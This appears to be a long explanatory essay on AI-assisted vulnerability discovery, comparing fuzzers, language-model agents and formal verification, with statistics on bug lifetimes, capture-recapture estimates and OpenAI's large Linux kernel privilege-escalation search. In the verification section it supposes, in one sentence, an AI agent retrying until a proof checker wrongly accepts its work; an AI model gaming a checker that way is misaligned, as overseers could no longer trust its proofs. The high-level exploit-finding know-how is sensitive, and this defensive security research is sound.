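Team Atlanta's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs* tested whether a fuzzer and AI agents could find more bugs together. The team, which had won a US government competition for automated bug-finding, collected 54 vulnerabilities in 22 Java projects. It first ran the Java fuzzer Jazzer alone. With three processor cores for 12 hours per target, Jazzer triggered eight of the vulnerabilities. With 50 cores for 24 hours, it again triggered eight.

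Even in the larger run, Jazzer never reached the dangerous code for 25 of the vulnerabilities. It reached the code for another 21 but didn't trigger the flaw. Many of them needed input with a precise structure, such as a valid archive file with particular contents, which random changes rarely produce. Half of the targets reached 95 percent of their final coverage within 15 minutes.

The team's system, Gondar, starts with a list of places where a program does something potentially dangerous, such as running a system command or querying a database. An AI agent and other filters discard the harmless ones, cutting the list from thousands of places to a few hundred. A second agent writes inputs meant to reach each remaining place, and a third tries to turn those inputs into ones that trigger a flaw. Jazzer runs at the same time and mutates all the inputs the agents produce, including the ones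 that failed.

With its best model, Gondar triggered 41 of the 54 vulnerabilities. It found seven vulnerabilities in the benchmark only when its agents and the fuzzer, Jazzer, worked together. For one in the Apache ZooKeeper server software, an agent produced an archive file that was nearly right, and Jazzer made the final change by mutating it.

The combination was also cheap. Using GLM-5, a model whose weights anyone can download, Gondar triggered 35 vulnerabilities for $392, or about $11 each. The larger Jazzer run triggered eight for $3,264, or $408 each. However, Team Atlanta built both the system and the benchmark, and planted 15 of the 54 flaws itself. Gondar also looks for specific dangerous operations, so it would have less of an advantage on flaws that don't involve them.

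### A new kind of reasoning, or cheap attention?

Carlini and colleagues see a qualitative difference from earlier methods, but Typanski (2026), in *90 Days Later*, sees "a difference of scale". Typanski works on Zeek, a roughly 30-year-old C++ program that monitors network traffic. Its developers had long known that the older parts contained flaws and could find some when they looked deeply, but neither they nor attackers had time to find them all.

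How people run AI searches fits this second view. Running a model a thousand times over OpenBSD, or using a script to go through every file in Linux, gives an ordinary reading to far more code than reviewers could cover. Finding the faulty loop in server firmware and the flaws in EPICS also seems to have required little more than careful reading.

Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* tested whether finding such flaws requires an exceptional model. Vidoc ran two publicly available models three times each on files containing flaws Anthropic had already published.

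| Flaw | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Overflow in the FreeBSD operating system | found in 3 of 3 runs | found in 3 of 3 runs |
| Forged certificates accepted by Botan, an encryption library | found in 3 of 3 runs | found in 3 of 3 runs |
| TCP flaw in OpenBSD | found in 3 of 3 runs | found in 0 of 3 runs |
| H.264 flaw in FFmpeg | partial | partial |
| Certificate flaw in wolfSSL, another encryption library | partial | partial |

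The best wolfSSL run was only partly right. The model flagged a missing check in the right function, but its explanation was that a hash value (a short digest of the data being signed) could have the wrong length. The actual flaw was that the code could accept a type of hash unsuitable for the key. A developer who followed the model's explanation might have fixed the wrong problem.

Vidoc Security sells a product that finds and fixes vulnerabilities, and its article ends by promoting that product. The company therefore has an interest in concluding that suitable models are widely available and that the hard part is organizing the work around them. It also knew which files to search. The models chose how to divide each file, but they didn't have to find the file among all the others. Scanning one file cost less than $30, while much of the $20,000 that Carlini and colleagues spent on OpenBSD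 went to searching code that didn't contain this flaw.

The OpenBSD result suggests that attention is not enough unless the model also understands code well. Both models examined the same file three times, and only one found the flaw. That is a small sample, but Carlini noticed a similar difference in Linux. When he repeated his search with Anthropic models that were six and eight months old, they found only a small fraction of the bugs.

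Whether AI search differs in kind from older methods also depends on which method it is compared with. It does differ in kind from fuzzing, because a fuzzer can't detect that a 32-bit counter doesn't fit in a 16-bit table until some input makes the program fail, while a model can reason about the mismatch from the code. Human experts have always been able to reason this way, and they can follow the explanation of every flaw listed in the table. Compared with expert review, AI mainly increases the amount of code that people can afford to have read. The TCP flaw in OpenBSD is the strongest evidence that AI does more than that, because competent people had probably looked at that code.

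If AI found most of these bugs because it can examine code at little expense, it should find many more in neglected software. But it may not, because the security expert Bruce Schneier and his coauthor David Lie expected models to do worst on software unlike their training data, such as industrial control systems and medical devices, in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an April 2026 essay on Schneier on Security. An AI search did quickly find old flaws in the control software EPICS, which is fairly close to their description, but this is only one case.

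### Flaws that AI searches miss

Most runs find nothing serious, or nothing at all. Carlini and colleagues ran their models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in projects from OSS-Fuzz. Mythos Preview caused roughly 600 crashes, so more than 90 percent of its runs ended without one. Many of those entry points may have had no flaw to find. But Claude Opus 4.6 caused at most about 275 crashes on the same set, so it caused none at more than 300 entry points where Mythos Preview did. A clean result from Opus 4.6 would therefore have been weak evidence that the code was sound.

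Some runs fail for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the code. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent on a long task has to condense its earlier work. Park and Yun found that their agents sometimes lost track afterward and repeated the same steps without making progress. They added time warnings and a 12-hour limit. The agents also tended to look only at the latest entries in a project's history, so they could miss the origins of an old flaw. To address this, Park and Yun shuffled the history before the agents saw it.

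Different models also find different flaws. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports that the security company Echo ran three models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese company Z.ai, on the same versions of three widely used projects. The models produced 446 findings, which Echo reduced to 121 distinct potential issues by removing repeats, false alarms, documented behaviour and findings in code that an attacker couldn't reach.

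All three models found only one of the 121. Two models found another 20, and a single model found each of the remaining 100. On average, each model found about 48 issues and missed 73 that at least one of the others found. Echo calls them potential issues, so some may not be real. False alarms that survived the checks would make the overlap look smaller than it is, because two models are less likely to report the same false flaw than the same real one.

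Zeek's experience is a useful check because its developers had to confirm and fix what the searches found. They first searched the program themselves with OpenAI's models. The security company Trail of Bits then reported 37 issues from its own AI search, only 12 of which the developers had found. Trail of Bits later reported another 39, six of which the developers already knew about. Canada's signals intelligence agency found 42, of which 27 were already known. At least four searches independently found the same flaw, but only one found a serious memory error triggered by a certain script function.

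The maintainer of radare2, a tool for analysing compiled programs, had a similar surprise. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) describes fixing everything that an OpenAI security tool had found earlier in the year, then receiving 372 more reports from Anthropic's scanner in the autumn. The project has more than a million lines of code and depends mostly on one person, who had used static analysis and fuzzing for years.

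A model can also examine flawed code and wrongly conclude that it is safe. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* gives an example from Little CMS, a library that converts colours between devices. The library checks that an image's colour model matches the one it expects, which normally guarantees that both have the same number of colour channels. But a special value meaning "any colour model" passes the check without a comparison. Much later, in a different file, the library reads 13 channels from memory that holds far fewer. A model that reads the check can easily assume it works. A fuzzer is likely to miss the flaw too, because nothing visible happens when the mismatch first arises.

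CODE-AUGUR, a system from the National University of Singapore, is designed to expose such mistakes. Whenever the model judges code safe, it must add the assumption behind that judgement to the program as an assertion. In Little CMS, the assertion would require the two channel counts to be equal. A fuzzer then searches for an input that violates the assertion, guided by how close each attempt comes. The system found 34 to 370 percent more bugs than other AI systems on two benchmarks. It also found 22 previously unknown vulnerabilities.

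The written assumptions also give developers a partial record of what the model checked, which an ordinary AI search that finds nothing may not leave. But if the model is wrong about what the code should do, it may write an assertion for the wrong rule, and the fuzzer will test that rule instead.

### False reports and severity ratings

AI reports are very reliable when a crash confirms the flaw. Carlini and colleagues had no false alarms in FFmpeg, where AddressSanitizer checked every finding. All the radare2 reports included crash logs and steps to reproduce the problem, and pancake found no false alarms among them.

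Reports are less reliable without that confirmation. The first systematic search by Zeek's developers produced 68 findings rated high severity, 23 medium and 55 low. Typanski says a decent share were real. But some were unverified because they depended on conditions that were hard to reproduce, such as communication between several machines. Others were in rarely used functions or in components that are off by default, and in some cases the model was wrong about which attacks Zeek is meant to withstand. Typanski considered the reports from Trail of Bits far better, because each included a script that reproduced the problem.

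Checking possible bugs can take longer than finding them. At the time of his talk, Carlini had several hundred crashes in the Linux kernel that he hadn't reported because he hadn't had time to validate them. A model can do some of this checking. *Finding Bugs using LLMs*, by an engineer at the database company Materialize, compares two versions of Claude Opus in a limited test. The newer version found no more bugs, but it raised fewer false alarms because it read more of the surrounding code to see whether a bug could really occur. The extra reading also made it considerably more expensive to run.

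Logic bugs, which break a program's own rules and usually cause no crash, are the hardest to confirm, because the model often has to infer the rule as well as find the violation. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested four ways of using language models to look for them and found that the simplest worked best. That is encouraging for developers who want to try it, but someone still has to decide whether the program's behavior was intended.

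Anthropic has published more about how well its model rates severity than about how often it reports flaws that don't exist. Security contractors reviewed 198 of the model's vulnerability reports by hand. Their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89 percent of cases and differed by more than one level in about 2 percent. Schneier on Security points out that these figures don't show how often the model flagged sound code before anyone filtered its output. Schneier and Lie also cite independent tests of similar models. In those tests, the models that found nearly every real bug also reported plausible but imaginary flaws in patched code.

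More narrowly, the 198 reports suggest that developers can use the model's ratings to decide which of its filtered reports to read first. But the contractors worked for Anthropic, and a severity rating also depends on what a project's developers consider serious. Zeek's developers originally rated any crash from uncontrolled memory growth as high severity, then lowered the rating to medium after the reports arrived.

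Some large organizations have found the reports valuable enough to change their priorities. According to a ProPublica investigation republished on Techdirt, Mythos Preview found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint, Microsoft's collaboration program, in April 2026. When an engineer asked in a May meeting whether the model had lived up to the hype, a manager said yes. By then, Microsoft was finding bugs faster than it could patch them.

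Zeek's developers faced the same problem with far fewer people. At one point they had 105 distinct security issues open. Many reports came with a patch written by a model, but the developers accepted only about half of the patches, almost always with changes. The rejected patches were often too narrow or too restrictive, or didn't meet the project's coding standards. The developers took about three months to fix everything outsiders had reported.

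## What years without a discovery say about the flaws that remain

Zeek's developers had long known that their older code contained flaws. Most people who rely on a program know much less about it, and many assume that code is probably safe if it has survived twenty years of checking. This is partly reasonable, because a failed search for a flaw makes the flaw less likely to exist, but how much less likely depends on what the search could have found.

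### The argument from survival

The argument needs five premises, and the cases so far give reason to doubt each of them:

1. People kept checking the code. In practice the checking may have stopped without anyone noticing, as in the roughly 20 percent of OSS-Fuzz projects stuck in failed builds.
2. Their methods could detect the flaw. None of the fuzzers running on NSS could pass an oversized signature to the code that mishandled it.
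3. Each year gave them a new chance. Decoding more videos with a handful of slices per frame gave fuzzers no new chance of finding the FFmpeg flaw.
4. Anyone who found the flaw would have told the developers. Attackers keep quiet, as they did about the SQLite flaw that Google identified in 2025.
5. The danger stayed the same. In NSS, old code became exploitable only when programmers later reorganized it.

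Serious flaws can survive decades of heavy use, which people also tend to count as a kind of checking. Nearly 70 percent of websites use the programming language PHP, yet in October 2026 security officials warned of two critical flaws in it that had existed for decades. *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026) reports that an OpenAI model helped find one of them. The flaws let an attacker take over a web server without a password, and Wikipedia took some services offline until it could install the fix. Researchers at the security company Wiz said that exploiting the flaws required "an exceptionally complex chain of steps". Ordinary visitors would almost never go through such steps by accident, so decades of heavy use provided little evidence about whether the flaws were there.

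### What twenty clean years are worth

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, can quantify this argument. In a hypothetical group of 2,000 programs, half contain one serious flaw, and each year checking has a 20 percent chance of finding a flaw that is still there. The chance that a flaw escapes for twenty years is 0.8<sup>20</sup>, or about 1.2 percent, so about 12 of the 1,000 flawed programs would still have a clean record, along with all 1,000 sound ones. A program with a clean record would therefore have about a 1 percent chance of being flawed.

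Now suppose the method can't detect 30 percent of the flaws at all. Those 300 flaws all go undetected, along with about eight of the other 700. That leaves 308 flawed programs among the 1,308 with clean records, or 24 percent.

| Years without a discovery | Chance of a flaw if the method can detect all flaws | Chance of a flaw if it can't detect 30 percent of them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 percent | 50 percent |
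| 5 | 25 percent | 35 percent |
| 10 | 10 percent | 27 percent |
| 20 | 1 percent | 24 percent |
| 40 | 0.01 percent | 23 percent |

If some flaws are undetectable by the current method, the first ten years without a discovery nearly halve the risk, and the next thirty hardly change it. Repeating the method forever would never bring the risk below 300 in 1,300, or 23 percent. A single clean result from a different method, with a 50 percent chance of detecting any flaw that remains, would lower it from 24 to 13 percent.

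The 30 percent figure is invented, and nobody knows the true share for a real program. Team Atlanta's experiment suggests that it can be much higher, since Jazzer missed 46 of the 54 vulnerabilities (85 percent) even with far more computing power. If 85 percent of flaws were undetectable, a clean record could never lower a 50 percent chance that a flaw exists to less than 46 percent. But Team Atlanta chose the 54 vulnerabilities for a benchmark, so they may have been harder for a fuzzer to find than typical ones.

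Large programs have many flaws, and the same arithmetic applies to each. Suppose a program starts with 100, of which 30 are undetectable. Its developers will find about 14 in the first year and almost none in the twentieth. By then they will have fixed 69, and the drop in reports will make the program look nearly free of flaws, although 31 remain.

### How old a flaw is

The age of a flaw depends on which event you count from. In 2026, FFmpeg's flaw was 23 years old counting from the mistake, or 16 counting from the change that made it dangerous. Counting from the first release with that change could give a third figure.

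The right date to start counting from depends on the question. Someone reading FFmpeg's code could have noticed the confusion over −1 at any time since 2003, but a fuzzer had no vulnerability to find until 2010. Attackers could exploit it only once people were running an affected version. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (Blessing, Specter and Weitzner, 2021) therefore distinguishes a flaw's exploitable lifetime from its codebase lifetime. The exploitable lifetime runs from the release of the first affected version until users install the fix. The codebase lifetime is the time it takes someone to notice the flaw in the code.

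Researchers who study thousands of flaws can't trace each one by hand, so they usually look up which earlier change wrote the lines that a fix modified. This can give the wrong date for a flaw's origin if someone has since reorganized the code, or if developers combined several changes into one before adding them to the project.

The records may also not go back far enough to show a flaw's true age. Linus Torvalds moved Linux to Git, the system that now records its changes, on 16 April 2005 and left out the earlier history. Any older flaw therefore appears in Git to date from that day. The flaw described in *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* dates from September 2003, so a study relying on Git would underestimate its age by about 19 months.

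### How long known flaws lasted

Four studies give an idea of how long flaws typically last. In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter (2006) followed OpenBSD for seven and a half years from 1998. They couldn't date the flaws already in the code, so they measured their lifetimes from the start of the study. The median of 2.6 years for these flaws is therefore a minimum.

In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2022) used the ages of the lines each fix touched to estimate when the flaw was introduced. They couldn't date any single flaw exactly, but they expected the errors to even out over a large sample. Flaws lasted about four years on average, with project averages ranging from about two years in Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome, to about seven in OpenSSL.

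Blessing and colleagues measured how long flaws in three encryption libraries (OpenSSL, GnuTLS and NSS) stayed exploitable, from the release of the first affected version to the release of the fix. The median was 4.18 years. Since many users install fixes late, the real exposure was longer. The researchers excluded flaws for which the public record listed only one affected version. When they checked several hundred such records, that entry was almost always wrong and would have made the flaw seem newer than it was.

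*Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (Przymus, Weiner and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,464 Linux kernel flaws that had received CVE numbers. Linux developers maintain several older versions of the kernel alongside the newest, and each needs its own fix. The study therefore counted a flaw separately for each version line, which produced 32,857 observations.

| Study | Lifetime runs from | Lifetime runs to | Typical lifetime |
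|---|---|---|---|
| Ozment and Schechter | the start of the study, for flaws already present | the fix | median of at least 2.6 years |
| Alexopoulos and colleagues | the estimated date of the faulty code | the fix | average of about 4 years |
| Blessing and colleagues | the first affected release | the release of the fix | median of 4.18 years |
| Przymus and colleagues | the change that introduced the flaw | the first fix in that version line | median of 5.4 years |

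The rising figures don't show that flaws are lasting longer, because the studies measured different things in different programs. Counting each version line separately also gives more weight to flaws that affect many versions, and those flaws tend to be older.

Przymus and colleagues found a median flaw lifetime of 3.0 years in the newest version line they studied, Linux 6.12, and 7.3 years in the oldest, Linux 5.4. They take this as a reason to use newer kernels, since fixes reach them sooner. Part of the difference probably comes from the ages of the version lines. Linux 5.4 came out in November 2019 with most of its flaws already in the code. If developers fixed one of those flaws in 2024, it would be at least four years old, however quickly they acted after learning of it.

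The kernel study gives little reason to think that a flaw left after twenty years is probably minor. It found practically no connection between severity scores and lifetimes. The median lifetime was higher for flaws rated critical (2,115 days) than for those rated low (1,562 days), though each group had fewer than 120 observations.

### The flaws missing from these figures

All four studies include only flaws that somebody found. Suppose a program gains flaws at a steady rate, and half are found after exactly two years and half after thirty. Someone who studies the program when it is twenty years old will find that every known flaw lasted two years, although the true average is 16.

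The real studies also left out flaws that nobody had found yet. OpenBSD's TCP flaw was in the code for almost the whole period that Ozment and Schechter examined, but nobody found it until 2026, so it doesn't appear in their figures. Blessing's group used vulnerabilities published from 2010 to 2020. For most or all of that time, NSS contained the flaw that Ormandy found in 2021, and OpenSSL contained the one that Google announced in 2024.

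The longest lifetime in the kernel study was 7,396 days, or just over 20 years, in all six version lines. That is exactly the time from the kernel's move to Git in April 2005 to mid-July 2025, so the study probably understates the age of the flaw or flaws behind this figure.

Headlines distort the picture in the opposite direction because news outlets are more likely to report a 27-year-old flaw than a four-year-old one. Any large collection of flaws should include a few very old ones. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution, in which a flaw's chance of discovery stays the same however long it has survived. If the average lifetime is four years, about one flaw in 850 would last at least 27 years. About six of Anthropic's 5,087 disclosed vulnerabilities could therefore be that old without any special explanation, provided the code itself was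 old enough.

A large share of very old flaws would be more surprising, because on the same assumptions 8 percent of flaws would last at least ten years and less than 1 percent at least twenty. Anthropic says that many of the flaws its model found are ten or twenty years old. If "many" means a large share, earlier methods probably had almost no chance of finding these flaws. A count of flaws by age would show whether the share is large.

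### Estimating how many flaws remain

Ecologists can estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, then checking how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. This method, called capture-recapture, can also estimate the number of flaws in a program from two independent searches.

Suppose one search finds 30 flaws, the other finds 20, and 12 are on both lists. The first search found 12 of the second's 20 flaws, or 60 percent. If it also found 60 percent of all the flaws, the total is 50. Multiplying the two counts and dividing by the number in common gives the same result (30 × 20 / 12 = 50). Together the searches found 38 different flaws, so about 12 remain.

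The estimate is too low when both searches tend to find the same flaws. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, of which 40 are easy to find and 60 can't be found by either search. If each search independently finds half of the easy flaws, each will find 20, and about 10 will be found by both. The estimate is then 20 × 20 / 10 = 40, which is correct for the easy flaws but omits the other 60.

If the searches tend to find different flaws, the estimate is too high. In a program with 50 flaws, two independent searches that each find 20 should have about eight in common. A fuzzer and a static analyser that each find 20 might share only four, since Hassler and colleagues found that such tools mostly detect different vulnerabilities. The estimate would then be 100, twice the true number.

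Published overlap figures are too uncertain to give a reliable count of the vulnerabilities that remain. Project Zero gives two estimates of the overlap between Fuzzilli, which found 37 vulnerabilities, and Big Sleep, which found 45. If those estimates are shares of all the vulnerabilities that either system found, a 25 percent overlap implies about 36 undiscovered vulnerabilities, while a 60 percent overlap implies about three.

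False alarms can also inflate the estimate. In Echo's comparison, three AI models reported roughly 48 issues each, and any two had about eight in common. That overlap implies a total of around 300 issues, of which the models found 121. But if half of the 100 issues that only one model reported were false, the models found 71 real issues and the estimated total falls to about 125.

False alarms matter less in the searches of Zeek, because its developers checked the results. Across three sets of outside reports, the share of flaws they already knew about ranged from 15 to 64 percent. Each figure could serve as an estimate of how complete the developers' own list was. The figures differ partly because the list kept growing and partly because Trail of Bits had no reason to report the same flaw twice.

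A small overlap between the flaws found by separate searches suggests that many more remain, as long as most of the reports are real and the searches covered the same code. A large overlap is weaker evidence that few remain, because the searches may have missed the same flaws. Researchers could get better estimates by running very different methods on the same version of a program and counting only confirmed flaws.

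### OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel

In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reported a much larger search, in which a single $1.2 million run of the company's automated system confirmed 948 local privilege-escalation flaws in the Linux kernel and wrote patches for them. These flaws let someone with limited access to a computer, such as an ordinary user account, take full control of it.

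Leong (2026), in *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux*, describes how AI agents divided the work. Scouts picked out promising code, and analysts searched it for suspicious logic. Other agents tried to reproduce each suspected flaw on an isolated virtual machine, and a final group tested whether an attacker could exploit it despite the kernel's standard defences.

The fullest figures come from a Russian technology site, in OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026).

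| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Lines of code examined closely | 2.8 million, or 7 percent of the kernel |
| Flaws reproduced | 1,724 |
| Flaws that gave full control in ordinary Linux systems | 948 |
| Flaws that leaked information | 291 |
| Attacks that gave full control in a hardened system | 21 |
| Attacks that leaked information in a hardened system | 25 |

People checked every attack and patch at the end. The cost was $1,279 for each of the 948 flaws, while hacking contests pay between $20,000 and $70,000 for a comparable attack, according to OpenNET. A flaw may have survived partly because it was too expensive to find, and in that case its long survival is weak evidence that it will stay undiscovered.

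The hardened system came from kernelCTF, a Google competition that restricts which parts of the kernel an attacker can reach. Only 21 of the 948 flaws, about 2 percent, gave full control there. Administrators can therefore protect a system from many undiscovered flaws by switching off features its users don't need. But 21 is still a large number for a system designed to resist such attacks, since competitors had demonstrated only 26 attacks of this type in kernelCTF in all of 2026.

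If the whole kernel had flaws at the same rate as the 7 percent examined, where the agents found 1,724, it would contain about 24,600. That estimate is probably too high, because the scouts chose the code where flaws seemed most likely, although the agents presumably missed some flaws in the code they examined. They also found one flaw outside the kernel, in QEMU, the emulator that isolated their test machines.

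*OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that a third of the flaws were being publicly discussed. If the public discussions were an independent sample, capture-recapture would imply that people had publicly identified about a third of all such flaws. The true share is probably lower, since other people had been searching the kernel with similar AI models and would tend to find the same flaws. For the same reason, developers shouldn't count on being the only ones to know about a flaw that AI has found. Google and Anthropic, for example, found the EDK II flaw within months of each other.

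### Stronger models and the same kernel

OpenAI also reports that stronger models find more vulnerabilities. Its *Patch the Planet*, published in June 2026, counted 24 working privilege-escalation attacks from an earlier search of the kernel with GPT-5.5-Cyber. Less than five months later, the number was 948.

The increase doesn't all come from the model. The June search also found hundreds of issues for which the system hadn't produced a working attack, and OpenAI may have improved the agents or spent more on the later run. Accounts of the November run also disagree about which model was used. OpenNET names GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Cyber, while Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026) names GPT-6 Cyber. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, describes it only as an unreleased model.

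Anthropic's test on OSS-Fuzz projects is a cleaner comparison because Mythos Preview and the older Opus 4.6 each had one attempt at each entry point. Mythos Preview caused more than twice as many crashes.

### Can developers find all the flaws?

Any given version of a program contains a finite number of flaws, so developers could in principle find and fix them all. People have long disagreed about whether developers can make real progress towards that. Rescorla (2005), in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?*, argued that if a program has very many flaws, removing one hardly reduces what attackers can find, while announcing it helps them attack everyone who hasn't installed the fix. His study covered 1,675 vulnerabilities in Linux and other large systems, and Blessing and colleagues describe its evidence for the benefits of disclosure as inconclusive.

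Ozment and Schechter's study of OpenBSD was partly a reply. They found strong statistical evidence that, over time, people were reporting fewer of the flaws that had been in the code from the start. The decline was slow, but it suggested that years of work were leaving fewer of these flaws to find.

OpenBSD's more recent history makes that result look less reassuring. Anthropic announced the 27-year-old TCP flaw in April 2026. In June OpenAI reported a 23-year-old flaw in the kernel that let an ordinary user take full control, and in October Calif described its 37-year-old bug. Two of the three were already in the code when Ozment and Schechter's study ended in 2005, and the third, which dates from about 2003 if its reported age is right, probably was too. The decline they measured was real, but it covered only the flaws that people could find with the methods of that time.

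In 2026, Firefox also wrongly appeared to have few flaws left. Two days before the Berlin round of Pwn2Own, a contest that pays researchers for demonstrating attacks on up-to-date software, Mozilla fixed a flaw found by an OpenAI model. According to OpenAI, the fix led five of the six teams entered against Firefox to withdraw. Nobody demonstrated a successful attack on the browser. If all five teams had been relying on that flaw, capture-recapture would suggest that very few others were left. Yet by November an OpenAI model had found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox, according to an Axios report quoted by Slashdot. Some of the 81 may have been introduced recently, and not all would have been enough to win the contest, but the teams had probably also been looking in similar places.

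The way developers fix flaws provides better evidence for exhaustion. In the kernel study by Przymus and colleagues, half of the fixes added no more than four lines of code, while the median change that introduced a flaw added 56. Such small repairs probably create few new flaws. AI search can also catch mistakes soon after developers make them. Of five exploitable flaws that OpenAI reported in Chrome's V8, developers fixed three within days of introducing them.

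But most programs keep changing. Blessing and colleagues estimated that OpenSSL gained at least one vulnerability for every thousand lines of new code. At one per thousand lines, a program that grows by 10,000 lines a year gains ten flaws a year. If its developers find 20 percent of the existing flaws each year, the number of flaws will settle at 50, because they will then find as many each year as they add.

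If a better method doubles the rate of discovery to 40 percent, they will find 20 flaws in the first year, 16 in the second and fewer each year after that, until the number is back to ten a year. By then the program will still have 25 flaws. It is safer than before, but the fall in discoveries after the first year doesn't mean the flaws are about to run out.

A rise in reports can also mislead. From 2006 to 2018 the Linux kernel received about 84 CVE numbers a year, according to figures cited by Przymus and colleagues. In February 2024 the kernel's developers took over the numbering and began giving a number to almost any fix for a weakness. The average rose to 14 a day, mostly because of this change in counting.

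People are most likely to find and fix every flaw in code that rarely changes, because each fix permanently reduces the number left. Even there, a searcher who stops finding flaws has run out of only those that the current method can find.

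## What mathematical proof adds, and where it stops

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote around 1970 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Formal verification, like the sound static analysis of the Airbus software, can show that a program has no flaws that violate its written specification, provided the proof's assumptions are true.

### A proof about the ten-slot buffer

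This function copies arriving items into the ten-slot buffer:

```c
void store(int items[], int count) {
    int i = 0;
    while (i < count && i < 10) {
        buffer[i] = items[i];
        i = i + 1;
    }
}
```

A short argument shows that the function never writes outside slots 0 to 9, whatever arrives:

1. When the program first reaches the loop's test, `i` is 0.
2. Suppose `i` is between 0 and 10 when the program reaches the test. If the loop continues, `i` must be below 10, so the write goes to one of slots 0 to 9. Then `i` grows by one, which leaves it between 1 and 10 for the next test.
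3. So `i` is between 0 and 10 at every test, and every write lands inside the buffer.

If the programmer had typed `i <= 10` by mistake, step 2 would fail, because `i` could be 10 during the write.

Suppose one customer sends ten items and the next sends three. The function overwrites slots 0 to 2 and leaves the first customer's items in slots 3 to 9. If the server sends back the whole buffer, the second customer receives seven items that belong to the first. The proof is still correct, since the function never wrote outside the buffer, but a function that did nothing would also meet the specification.

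A stronger specification could require every slot after the last new item to be empty. The proof would then fail until the programmer added code to clear those slots. But somebody has to think of the leak before writing that requirement.

The proof also doesn't cover reads. If the calling code passes on a `count` the sender has exaggerated, the function may read past the end of the message, much as OpenSSL did in Heartbleed.

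### The cost of proving seL4

The best-known verified program is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls memory and passes messages between programs. Its developers announced the main proof in 2009. The proof established that, for every input, the C code does exactly what its specification says (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026, *The proof is in the spec*).

The work took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, or about 23 lines of proof per line of code, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). At the same effort per line, the Linux kernel's roughly 40 million lines would take about 92,000 person-years, which helps explain why most old software never had a proof.

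seL4's developers reported that testing had found 16 defects in the C code and that the proof exposed another 144. But seL4 was new, so these counts don't show how many flaws a proof would find in code that people have tested for decades.

The original proof left out about 600 lines of assembly code and the code that starts the kernel. It also assumed that the compiler and hardware worked correctly, although the team later extended the proof to the compiled program on some processors.

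### What a proof relies on

A proof about code depends on the specification, the hardware, the surrounding code, the proof checker, and usually the compiler, all of which have failed in practice.

WPA2, for many years the main security protocol for Wi-Fi, is a famous case of an incomplete specification. Researchers had proved that the procedure two devices use to agree on an encryption key was secure. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker within radio range could still make devices reuse a key, which could expose their traffic. The proof had established that the key stayed secret, but its model of the protocol didn't cover when a device should install the key. The proof concerned the protocol's design rather than a particular program, but almost every Wi-Fi device used that design.

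Hardware can also behave in ways that a proof doesn't model. In January 2018, researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw in many Intel processors that let ordinary programs read the operating system's memory. seL4's code still matched its specification, but its developers had to change the kernel to protect it on affected processors.

The proof checker is itself a program with bugs. In 2020, Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues wrote that people had found about one critical bug a year in Coq, a widely used checker since renamed Rocq. Such a bug can let someone prove a false statement. Lean, a newer system, reduces the risk by keeping its checking program small. Programmers have also written several independent versions of that program, according to Lean (2026), so a false proof would have to get past every version a cautious user runs. People seldom run into checker bugs by accident, but an AI agent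 that keeps retrying until the checker accepts its work has many more chances to hit one.

Compilers are much larger than proof checkers, and they make more mistakes. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang and colleagues (2011) tested them with Csmith, a program that writes random C programs. Each program had only one correct result, so if the versions compiled by two compilers gave different results, at least one compiler was wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested sometimes turned a correct program into a faulty one without warning.

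One of those compilers was CompCert, which comes with a proof that the compiled program behaves as its C source does. The proof took about three person-years and 42,000 lines, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) reports that the proofs are eight times as long as the compiler.

Yang and colleagues found bugs in the part of CompCert that first processes the source code, which the proof didn't cover at the time. They also found that its formal model of the PowerPC processor omitted the requirement that a certain number fit into 16 bits, so CompCert could produce an instruction that the processor didn't have, though the next tool in the chain rejected it. But after six years of processor time, Csmith had found in CompCert's verified optimizations none of the kind of errors it had found in every other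 compiler. This is good evidence for the proof because the same test had worked so well on the other compilers.

Verifiers can avoid trusting a compiler by proving properties of the compiled program. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports such a proof for a complete Linux program on x86, the type of processor in most PCs and servers. The method works for any programming language, but it requires an accurate model of the processor's instructions. CompCert's PowerPC bug shows how such a model can be wrong.

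### Bugs at the edge of verified code

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017) describes 16 bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found by reading and testing the code of three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. A distributed system runs on several computers that must agree on shared data even when messages arrive late or machines fail. Some of the bugs crashed servers or returned wrong results.

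| Where the bug lay | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Unverified code connecting the system to the network and disk | 11 |
| The specification | 3 |
| The verification tools | 2 |
| The verified protocol code | 0 |

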